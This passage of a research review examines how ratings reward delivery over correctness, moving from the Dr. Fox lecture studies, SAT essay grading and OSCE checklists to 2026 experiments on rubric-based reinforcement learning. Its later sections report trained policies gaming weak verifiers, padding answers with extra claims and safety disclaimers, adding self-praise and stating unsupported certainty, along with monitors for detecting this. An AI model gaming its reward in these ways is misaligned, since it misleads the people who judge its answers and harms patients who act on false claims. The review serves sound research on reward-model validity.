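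The size of each effect depends on how much the experimenters varied content and delivery. Abrami and colleagues warned that most lecturers fall between the very expressive and very flat deliveries in these videos. If the two deliveries had been more alike, delivery would have seemed less important. A test that crosses content with delivery to compare their effects on a reward model has the same limitation.

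A rater who gives some credit for delivery is using a real, if weak, sign of good teaching. Feldman (2007) found an average correlation of 0.27 across 32 studies between students' ratings of a teacher's enthusiasm and the students' academic results. In three controlled experiments with 1,465 participants in total, Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer found that expressive teachers received better evaluations and that their students learned more (*Teacher’s nonverbal expressiveness boosts students’ attitudes and achievements*).

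Interesting but irrelevant details can make an explanation less useful. Strømsø describes a lecture on lightning in which some students also heard about topics like the danger to swimmers and golfers. These students remembered and understood less of the main explanation. In a similar experiment with written texts, readers learned less when the text included such details, even though they recognized that the details were less important than the main ideas.

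### Whether Dr. Fox fooled anyone

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students. They tested several explanations for the good ratings, including a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items, ignorance of game theory, and deference to a supposed world authority. They also added a direct question about whether the students had learned anything.

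Every group again gave good ratings. But most students said they had learned nothing new, and those who knew some game theory recognized that the lecture was meaningless but still found Dr. Fox engaging. Peer and Babad concluded that the film entertained students but did not convince them that they had learned.

The phrase "ruled out" in their subtitle is too strong. Strømsø notes that about 30% of the students did report learning something. He suspects this reflects people's general difficulty in judging their own knowledge, which a lively lecturer might make worse. Being asked whether they had learned anything, which the 1970s audiences were not, may also have made students reconsider a talk they had simply enjoyed.

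The most useful lesson for RLHF is that ratings depend on the question asked. The same student could rate Dr. Fox highly and admit to having learned nothing, so a high rating didn't always mean that the lecture had fooled the student. Likewise, an annotator choosing the better of two answers may pick the persuasive one because it was enjoyable to read, without believing it. The reward model is trained only on the choice, which doesn't record whether the annotator believed the answer or just enjoyed it. Asking annotators separately which answer is more accurate would recover some of that information, but not from those whom the answer had fooled.

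### The SAT essay

The Doctor Fox raters had a short questionnaire and no training, whereas graders of the essay on the SAT, an American college admission test, were trained and had an official guide and worked examples. The College Board, which runs the test, added the 25-minute essay in March 2005. Students had to take a position on a broad question and support it. Two readers each gave the essay a single overall score from 1 to 6, or 0 if it was blank, off-topic or illegible. If their scores differed by more than one point, an expert reader settled the score.

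Les Perelman, who directed the writing program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied every graded sample essay that the College Board had made public. The three collections contained 15, 23 and 16 essays, according to an article quoted in *Brevity Is the Deathknell for a Good SAT Score* (2005). The shortest essays, at around 100 words, got the lowest grade, and the longest, at around 400, got the highest. Perelman claimed that someone who graded the samples by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time.

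Three College Board researchers replied with a much larger sample. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality*, analyzed 2,820 essays from the first three rounds of the test and found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score. Word count explained 39% of the variation in scores. The essays averaged 290 words, with a standard deviation of 81.5, and the combined scores of the two readers averaged 7.1 out of 12, with a standard deviation of 1.7. These figures give the prediction

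$$\text{score} \approx 7.1 + 0.62 \times \frac{1.7}{81.5} \times (\text{words} - 290)$$

or about 1.3 more points for every extra 100 words. The formula predicts 6.2 for an essay of 220 words. One such essay actually scored 11, so length was far from decisive.

Perelman may have found a stronger pattern because the College Board had picked his samples to illustrate each grade. A set with many very good and very bad essays will show a stronger correlation between length and score than ordinary essays, most of which fall in the middle. His 90% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the test as a whole, but a correlation of 0.62 still supports his point that longer essays usually scored higher.

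Graders may not have rewarded essay length itself. Kobrin and colleagues argue that a writer needs some space to develop a point of view, which graders were supposed to reward. In their data, essays that reached the second page scored 7.4 on average, compared with 5.3 for those that didn't. After adjustment for word count, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. Large handwriting, which can carry an essay onto a second page without adding words, may therefore have earned some credit, though the adjustment may have missed other differences between very short essays and the rest.

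To tell these explanations apart, Kobrin and colleagues suggest writing essays that have the same topic and examples and differ only in length, then having graders score them as usual. Researchers who study reward models would call such essays counterfactual pairs.

Perelman also criticized the scoring for tolerating factual errors. In *New SAT*, an article for the Los Angeles Times, he quoted the official guide for scorers, which allowed errors of fact "that do not affect the quality of their essays". The guide's example of an acceptable error was the claim that the American Revolution began in 1842. One sample essay with a perfect score of 6 described two shots fired at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The attack, which began the American Civil War, came in early 1861 and involved about 4,000 shots.

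The College Board's list of qualities for graders to consider included clear reasoning, appropriate evidence, precise language and engagement with the reader, but not accuracy. Its researchers counted words, paragraphs, pages and uses of the first person, so their reply doesn't address the complaint about factual errors.

The policy was defensible because students had 25 minutes to answer an unexpected question and couldn't look up dates, and a writing test doesn't have to test knowledge of history. But the graders' scores then don't measure whether students support their arguments with true claims, and a student could invent a battle to support an argument without losing marks.

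The College Board changed the SAT essay's format and grading in March 2016. The Illinois State Board of Education's *SAT Essay webinar* (2019) describes the new version, in which students responded to a source text and graders gave separate scores for reading, analysis and writing. The reading score depended partly on whether the response was free of factual errors about the text. Graders could check for those errors because they had the text, much as the reward model in Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment could check an argument against the passage.

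### Two ways for a score to go wrong

The validity of a score is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret it. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, identified two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation is the failure to cover an important part of the construct, the quality that the score is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct.

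If the construct for the SAT essay is the ability to write a well-supported argument, a grading policy that excuses false evidence underrepresents it. Any credit that graders give for large handwriting adds construct-irrelevant variance. Differences in length are partly relevant and partly irrelevant, because developing an argument and padding it both add words.

The two threats call for different remedies. If graders penalized padding perfectly, they would remove some irrelevant variance, but an essay with an invented battle would still get full marks. Similarly, removing a reward model's length bias doesn't improve its ability to detect errors.

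Whether a rubric is flawed for leaving out a quality depends on what the assessment is meant to measure. If the SAT essay is meant to measure only fluent composition, its rubric doesn't need to score factual accuracy. Similarly, it is reasonable to reward a model for playing a stubborn grandmother who believes in penicillin, as long as nobody treats that reward as a measure of the quality of medical advice.

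Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, described validation as an argument with several steps, each needing its own evidence. For the SAT essay, these steps lead from a piece of writing to a judgment about an applicant:

| Inference | What has to hold for the SAT essay | Evidence or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the performance to a score | Graders reward good argument and writing | Readers usually had to be within a point of each other, but the guide excused factual errors |
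| Generalization: from this score to scores on similar tasks | The student would do about as well on another question | Perelman cited a national commission's view that one sample isn't enough |
| Extrapolation: from the test to the ability outside it | Timed essays reflect college writing | Perelman objected that most college writing involves planning, revision and familiar material |
| Decision: from the ability to an action | Colleges admit better-prepared students by using the score | The earlier steps have to hold first |

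Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a failure at another. If two readers give the same essay a 6, their agreement supports the scoring step but doesn't show whether the writer can write a good research paper.

A developer who wants to use a reward model's score to measure the quality of medical advice needs a similar argument. The developer must show that the score reflects accuracy on the tested answers, that this holds for other medical questions, and that it still holds when real patients ask them. For an expert persona, evidence from trivia questions or character role-play is weakest on the last two points.

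### Clinical role-play and checklists

Medical schools test practical skill by having students role-play a consultation. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through a series of stations, many of which have an actor playing a patient. Examiners usually score students with a checklist, giving credit for each item completed, such as asking about allergies.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that broader rating scales, on which examiners judge the quality of the whole performance, distinguished levels of skill better than checklists did. One explanation is that clinicians gather information more selectively as they gain expertise. Novices collect a great deal of information in no particular order and then try to make a diagnosis. Experts ask fewer questions, choose them according to the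 patient's answers, and skip steps that no longer matter, but a checklist gives them no credit for skipping those steps.

Consider an invented checklist for a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold. It has nine questions to ask and one item for giving the right advice, each worth a point. A trainee asks all nine questions and wrongly prescribes antibiotics, for a score of 9 out of 10. An experienced doctor asks the five questions that matter for this patient and correctly refuses, for a score of 6. If the advice item has weight $w$ instead, the totals are

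$$\text{trainee} = \frac{9}{9+w}, \qquad \text{doctor} = \frac{5+w}{9+w}$$

and the doctor comes out ahead only if $w$ is greater than 4. Including an item for the correct answer isn't enough, because a student can make up for a serious error with enough minor items.

A year earlier, Regehr and colleagues had compared checklists with experts' overall ratings in an examination of surgical skill. The experts' ratings were more consistent across stations than the checklist scores, and corresponded better to the candidates' level of training and to independent evaluations of the finished operations. Examiners often complete a checklist before giving an overall rating, which *The risks of thoroughness* treats as a confounder because the items might shape the rating. But Regehr and colleagues found that overall ratings were no more reliable or valid when examiners also had a checklist, so the checklist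 doesn't seem to explain why the experts' ratings did well.

Checklists can sometimes distinguish levels of expertise. When examiners assessed internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training at 27 stations, there was only one station where overall ratings rose with training but checklist scores didn't. Both rose equally at 13 stations. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a checklist for heart ultrasound distinguished levels of expertise among 45 physicians and was more reliable than the overall rating. Examiners scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, so they could record how well a physician did each step. Operating an ultrasound machine may also suit a checklist better than interviewing a patient, because even an expert has to obtain most of the required views.

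Overall ratings depend on the examiner's judgment, and *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* warns that they are open to subjectivity and bias. Regehr and colleagues' result concerns ratings by experts. The Doctor Fox audiences also gave overall ratings, but they weren't experts in game theory, and most of their ratings reflected how engaging he was.

A preference-trained reward model is closer to an overall rating than to a checklist, since its annotators pick the better answer without having to count items. Those picks can resemble an expert examiner's ratings or the Doctor Fox ratings, depending on what the annotators know. For example, a cardiologist comparing two answers about heart failure may notice that the shorter one asks the right question, while a general annotator may notice only that the longer one sounds thorough.

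### Agreement without validity

Rubrics became popular partly because they help graders agree. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed the research and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable but don't make it valid by themselves. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise found that rubrics can lead graders to interpret students' work similarly, and called for more attention to validity. Most of the studies they reviewed didn't explain how the rubrics were developed or how their quality was established.

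A simple model shows how agreement can rise without any gain in validity. Let each grader's score be the sum of three independent parts: the answer's accuracy, its style, and an error peculiar to that grader. Every grader responds to accuracy and style in the same way. If these parts have variances $A$, $S$ and $E$, then

$$\text{correlation between two graders} = \frac{A+S}{A+S+E}$$

$$\text{correlation of one grader's score with accuracy} = \sqrt{\frac{A}{A+S+E}}$$

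In the first formula, agreement depends on $A + S$, so accuracy and a shared taste in style affect it equally. The next table compares graders without a rubric, graders whose rubric focuses them on style, and graders whose rubric focuses them on accuracy. The total variance is 4 in each case.

| | $A$ | $S$ | $E$ | Correlation between two graders | Correlation of one grader with accuracy | Correlation of many graders' average with accuracy |
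|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Style rubric | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy rubric | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Both rubrics raise agreement from 0.50 to 0.88, so a developer who measured only agreement couldn't tell them apart. The style rubric leaves an individual grader no better at judging accuracy. It also makes the average of many graders worse, because averaging removes individual errors but not the graders' shared preferences about style.

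The last column matters most for reward models. They learn from thousands of comparisons, so one annotator's mistakes tend to average out, but a preference that most annotators share becomes part of the score. A rubric can therefore give human annotations the low noise and high bias that Lambert associates with AI annotators.

Defenders of rubrics can fairly reply that this is an argument against bad criteria, not against written criteria. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed rubrics were only for grading. They recommend testing the limitations of rubrics empirically. A written criterion is also easier to criticize than an unstated preference. For example, Perelman could object to the SAT's treatment of facts because the College Board had put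 it in the scorers' guide.

Publishing the grading criteria can change students' work as well as how it is graded. Ellison, in *A systematic review of rubric types*, reports the criticism that rubrics encourage students to comply strategically with the listed criteria. Perelman similarly argued that the SAT would teach students to value quantity and form over content. Neither shows how common this is, but students who know that facts don't count have a clear incentive to spend their time on a longer conclusion instead.

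### Predictions for reward models

If reward models inherit these faults, better agreement among annotators shouldn't by itself make the models judge answers more accurately. Suppose a developer gives role-play annotators tighter instructions about voice and engagement. Their choices should become easier to predict, and the reward model's score on held-out comparisons should rise. But its ability to score a correct plain answer above a wrong persuasive one should stay the same or get worse. Ding and colleagues' role-play annotators disagreed little, which shows that they applied similar standards, but not that those standards would catch false medical advice.

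Checklist-style rewards should favor coverage. An answer that mentions every listed symptom, treatment and warning should outscore one that gives only the fact the patient needs, even if the longer answer gets that fact wrong. This prediction is strongest for rubrics with many equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. It would be weaker if the verifier judged how well each criterion was met, as the examiners did for heart ultrasound, or if a serious error capped the total score.

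Training probably won't do much to improve a quality that no criterion measures, but it won't necessarily make that quality much worse either. For example, Liao and colleagues' style training barely changed how well the policy handled what its character should know. The risk is greater when a policy can score higher on other criteria by sacrificing the unmeasured quality, as it could by inventing artefacts under the museum curator rubric.

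## Rubrics used as training rewards

Research on human graders suggests that rubrics can reward coverage over correctness, but it can't show what happens when a policy trains against a rubric thousands of times. Several teams measured this in 2026. None of them set out to test assigned roles, so their results concern only whether rubric rewards favor accurate and calibrated answers.

### From criteria to a single reward

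In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own rubric. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

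$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This is the share of the total weight that the answer earns, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a rubric is used to grade two answers to the patient who asks about antibiotics for a cold. One says only that colds are viral and antibiotics won't help. The other covers every item in the rubric but also falsely claims that antibiotics will stop the cold from reaching the chest.

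| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Thorough answer with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that viruses cause colds | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests ways to relieve symptoms | +3 | No | Yes |
| Names side effects of antibiotics | +3 | No | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | +2 | No | Yes |
| Contains a false medical claim | −4 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 8/16 = 0.50 | 12/16 = 0.75 |

The answer with the false claim scores higher. To reverse the order, the penalty for a false claim would have to exceed 8, which is more than twice the weight of any other item.

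Developers also use other formulas. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, subtract the penalties from the points earned, divide by the sum of the positive weights, and raise any negative result to 0. Let $S$ be the points earned minus the penalties, $W_+$ the sum of the positive weights, and $W_-$ the total size of the negative ones. The two rewards are then

$$\frac{S + W_-}{W_+ + W_-} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\!\left(0, \frac{S}{W_+}\right)$$

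The second formula scores the two answers 0.33 and 0.67. Both formulas rise with $S$, so they rank answers the same way unless an answer's penalties exceed its points. The second formula scores all such answers 0, so removing one false claim out of many may not raise a policy's reward.

### Credit for criteria the answer didn't meet

A rubric reward can fail in two ways. The verifier may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even perfect marking gives a bad answer a high score. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure these faults separately.

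They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

On answers from the untrained policy, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Its mistakes were mostly giving credit where the panel did not. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were mistakes of this kind, and only 4.4% wrongly withheld credit.

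During training, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 steps on 300 test prompts per subject. They looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training verifier accepted at one check after rejecting them at the previous one. Their exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

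If the verifier newly credits 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak verifier, start → end of training | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the panel judged the answers not to meet. With the strong verifier, this share showed no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

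The policy improved at first. Its medical reward, computed from the panel's unanimous verdicts, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about 19% of the gain. The paper reports a 25% loss, but its published scores don't support that figure. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

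Some of the rise in the exploitation rate would probably occur even if the policy didn't exploit anything. A verifier that makes random mistakes will sometimes credit a criterion it rejected at the previous check. As the policy runs out of real improvements, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit. The later declines in the panel's reward and the HealthBench score suggest that random mistakes don't explain the whole rise, but Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting.

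The panel isn't a perfect reference either. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81, while the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80 and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 75. The large gap between the two verifiers when the panel is the reference may therefore come partly from marking tendencies that the strong verifier shares with the panel.

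Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

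These categories suggest careless reading more than susceptibility to persuasion. However, GPT-5.4, which wrote the explanations behind them, was told to name the requirement that the verifier failed to enforce, so it had little opportunity to report that a confident tone had swayed the verdict.

Criteria that require judgment seem harder to mark consistently. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same research reports, the two models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. The models disagreed on about 28% of criteria that required critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% of those that required lists or depth.

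In Messick's terms, undeserved credit from a verifier is construct-irrelevant variance, and the runs with the strong verifier show that better verification reduces it.

### Errors that the rubric hardly counts

Better verification didn't improve the answers overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

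The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults. Criteria that required the verifier to check whether the answer's statements were true made up just 3.6%.

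Nearly half of the rubrics' weight was for specific true statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. But an answer could make the required statements, add several false ones, and lose very little of its score.

A policy that can't see the rubric can raise its score by mentioning more things that might be on it. Before training, the panel gave the model 0.75 on medical prompts when it could read the criteria and 0.25 when it couldn't. Evidently, it could produce much of the required content but had to guess which parts the rubric covered. During the medical run with the strong verifier, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

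Safety disclaimers increased the most, with the policy meeting 25.6% of the criteria for them before training and 60.4% afterward. A standard line about consulting a doctor can make an answer look careful without showing which of its claims are uncertain, so the increase isn't evidence of better calibration.

Leaving errors almost out of the score is construct underrepresentation, a gap that Liao and colleagues' role-play criteria share.

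Even without the rubric, the judges had criteria. Their instructions were to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions probably account for some of the reversal in favor of the original model. Also, no doctors compared the answers.

The scale for factual correctness also counted errors instead of measuring the share of claims that were wrong. One or two incorrect claims earned a 5, and three or four earned a 3. At the same 10% error rate, an answer with 10 claims would contain one error and earn a 5, while an answer with 30 claims would contain three and earn a 3.

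The data fit this account. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The share of correctness criteria that the policy met also rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%. Training on the rubric therefore seems to have made the policy say more, including more that was false, without making each claim less reliable, though the extra errors would still harm patients who acted on them. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar when they used a reward model to select replies for persuasiveness.

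The pattern held in the other runs to different degrees. The science run with the strong verifier came closest to even, but the trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric. On HealthBench's prompts, the medical policy's rating for factual correctness fell by 0.42 instead of 0.85. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges gave these ratings without any rubric, so the smaller drop must have come from the prompts themselves.

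### Rubrics for questions the evidence can't settle

A rubric may also reward certainty directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that a small packet of documents can't support. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer must say and which claims the evidence doesn't support.

In one task, the user asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The answer must be a single percentage with no hedging, but it must also be faithful to the evidence. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that the documents don't give a probability.

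A Claude Sonnet model wrote a 100-point rubric for this task. The rubric gave 15 points for avoiding hedges and uncertain language, and 20 for stating a preventive probability of 0.0% because no trials existed, although a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. An answer that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

This is close to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis, because a confident, unsupported answer scores higher than an honest one under the same prompt. But the result is partly due to the request. The user asked for both certainty and fidelity to the evidence, which conflict here, and the rubric awarded points for the certainty the user wanted.

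To find out how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had eleven language models write rubrics from the question and documents alone. For each rubric, another model wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored both this answer and a prepared honest answer, and a final model checked the first answer against the certificate. A rubric failed if the first answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one.

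On the 150 tasks used for the main comparison, failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. Results by type of task are available for three Claude models, whose rubrics failed on 52 to 60% of tasks with too little evidence, 16 to 24% of tasks with conflicting sources, and none of the tasks whose question contained a false premise. Rubric writers therefore seem much better at anticipating a plainly false claim than at recognizing when the evidence is insufficient to answer the question.

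Qin and colleagues also tested rubrics made directly from the certificates, which rewarded the required honest statements and gave zero to any answer with an unsupported claim. None of these rubrics failed in 45 tasks. This shows that the tasks can be scored properly, but the result isn't comparable with the 8 to 26%. The 45 tasks were especially hard, and the generated rubrics failed on them 36 to 98% of the time. The final check also used the same certificates as the rubrics, so an answer that violated them was likely to lose on both. Even without that overlap, zero failures in 45 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

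A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that a detailed rubric can do worse than a crude one because its criteria may require a claim that the evidence can't support.

The measured rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the answers written to score highly on them, and the judge's scores unchanged, and replaced only the checking model:

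| Checking model | Rubrics that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |

The other two models also flagged all 15 answers that Opus flagged. Opus also checked the answers in the main comparison, so the 8 to 26% might have been considerably higher with another checker. But the stricter models aren't necessarily right. GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, though Qin and colleagues found that these did depart from their certificates. One of the researchers had earlier rated 40 other answers and agreed with Opus on 38, which supports Opus's verdicts in general but doesn't settle the disputed ones.

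Generated rubrics did better when no model was trying to exploit them. In a test of 18 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each, and the judge picked the one that scored highest on a rubric written by Claude Opus. The chosen answer violated the certificate in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. The judge picked an honest answer in every task that had one, and all the violations came from the five tasks where Sonnet wrote none.

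The rubrics didn't simply reward caution either. On 48 questions that the documents could answer, rubrics written by three Claude models always scored the correct answer above both an overcautious answer and a confident wrong one. This test was easy, and the crude rubric also passed it.

Selecting the best of five answers puts much less pressure on a rubric than writing an answer to exploit it. Reinforcement learning probably falls between the two, but Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy on their rubrics, so where it falls is unknown.

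### Training with a bias that researchers added themselves

In ordinary training, researchers can't tell how much of a rising reward comes from better answers and how much from a verifier's hidden preferences. To reproduce reward hacking under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known preference to the verifier in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

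One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another looked for a single irrelevant feature. The training reward was

$$\text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The four features were particular words, a rigid format, phrases that bless the reader, and praise by the answer for itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each feature on medical conversations and on a task that tests whether a model follows instructions. In six of the eight runs, the training reward kept rising while the rubric score leveled off or fell.

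| Training reward | HealthBench score after medical training | IFBench score after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 | No hacking |
| Bonus for a rigid format | No hacking | 27.3 |

Self-praise is the feature most like a persuasive performance, because it claims the response is good without improving it. It also did the most harm in both tasks. In medicine, it turned a 4.6-point gain into a 6.7-point loss.

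The self-praise bias was also slow to appear. On the medical prompts, the policy began to exploit the bonus for blessings at about step 68 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 460. Wang and colleagues traced the difference to the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. Good answers were about as likely as bad ones to contain a blessing (odds ratio 1.02), but less likely to contain self-praise (odds ratio 0.57). Training spreads habits that accompany good answers, while the bonus for a habit found mostly in bad answers has to overcome the penalty for being bad. Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, but a developer who checked for biases only early in training could have missed the most harmful one.

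The experiment shows what a strong bias can do, but real verifiers may not have one this strong. A bonus of 0.5 is large when a rubric score above 0.5 counts as success. The rubric score also came from a language model, whose biases nobody measured.

### Remedies and their measured effects

A better verifier is the remedy with the clearest effect on training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall quality rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong verifier prevented much of the decline, but the trained policy was still rated lower overall than the original.

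Developers can also stop training before the policy deteriorates, if they know when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how probable those answers are with the rubric hidden and with it visible. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token, the signal is

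$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{rubric hidden}} - \ell_{\text{rubric visible}}$$

The measure is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each of the four main runs, it correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when that reward did. The weak verifier's reward kept rising, so it did not show that the panel's reward had peaked.

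But the panel's reward also comes from the rubric, so this signal can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the signal was still improving at the end of training, when judges without the rubric preferred the original model, so a developer who relied on it would have continued training.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began, but it doesn't repair the reward. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs with hacking. Two simpler monitors, which examined training one step at a time, each missed the hacking in three of those runs.

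Other remedies change the rubric itself. When Qin and colleagues added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, failures on the 45 hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Chance could explain the drops for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the instruction also made the rubrics reward needless caution.

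*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs each rubric before training. One model writes a flawed answer that meets every criterion, and a judge confirms the flaw. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, an answer named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital and gave full marks, so the revision added a check of the location.

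The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written in one attempt did so 70.1% of the time, and the best competing method 74.0%. Testing real answers was important, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible flaws without writing an answer. The number of criteria stayed nearly the same, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

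Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on the repaired rubrics, which gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubrics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with rubrics written in one attempt, and 24.3% after training with repaired ones. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, the strongest policy, whose corresponding win rates were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%.

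The length adjustment makes it less likely that these policies won just by writing more. But GPT-4.1 judged the results, and nobody counted the trained policies' false claims or tracked undeserved credit during training. The method also relies on a language model to confirm each flaw, so it can miss any persuasive error that the model fails to detect.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to faults or adding criteria aimed at specific ones, but they didn't test either. A rubric writer can more easily list the facts a good answer should contain than all the false claims a bad one might make. A single heavy penalty for any false claim would make that second list unnecessary, but the verifier would then have to identify false claims on its own.

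## Evaluation designs that separate persuasion from correctness

A developer who repairs a reward model or a rubric needs a test of whether the repair worked. Each experiment described so far varied only some of the relevant features. A complete test would vary correctness, persuasiveness and the role instruction.

### Building the crossed test

Researchers would start with several hundred questions whose answers specialists can check against sources, such as questions a patient might ask a GP about antibiotics and colds. For each question, they would need four replies: a correct and a wrong answer, each in a plain and a persuasive version.

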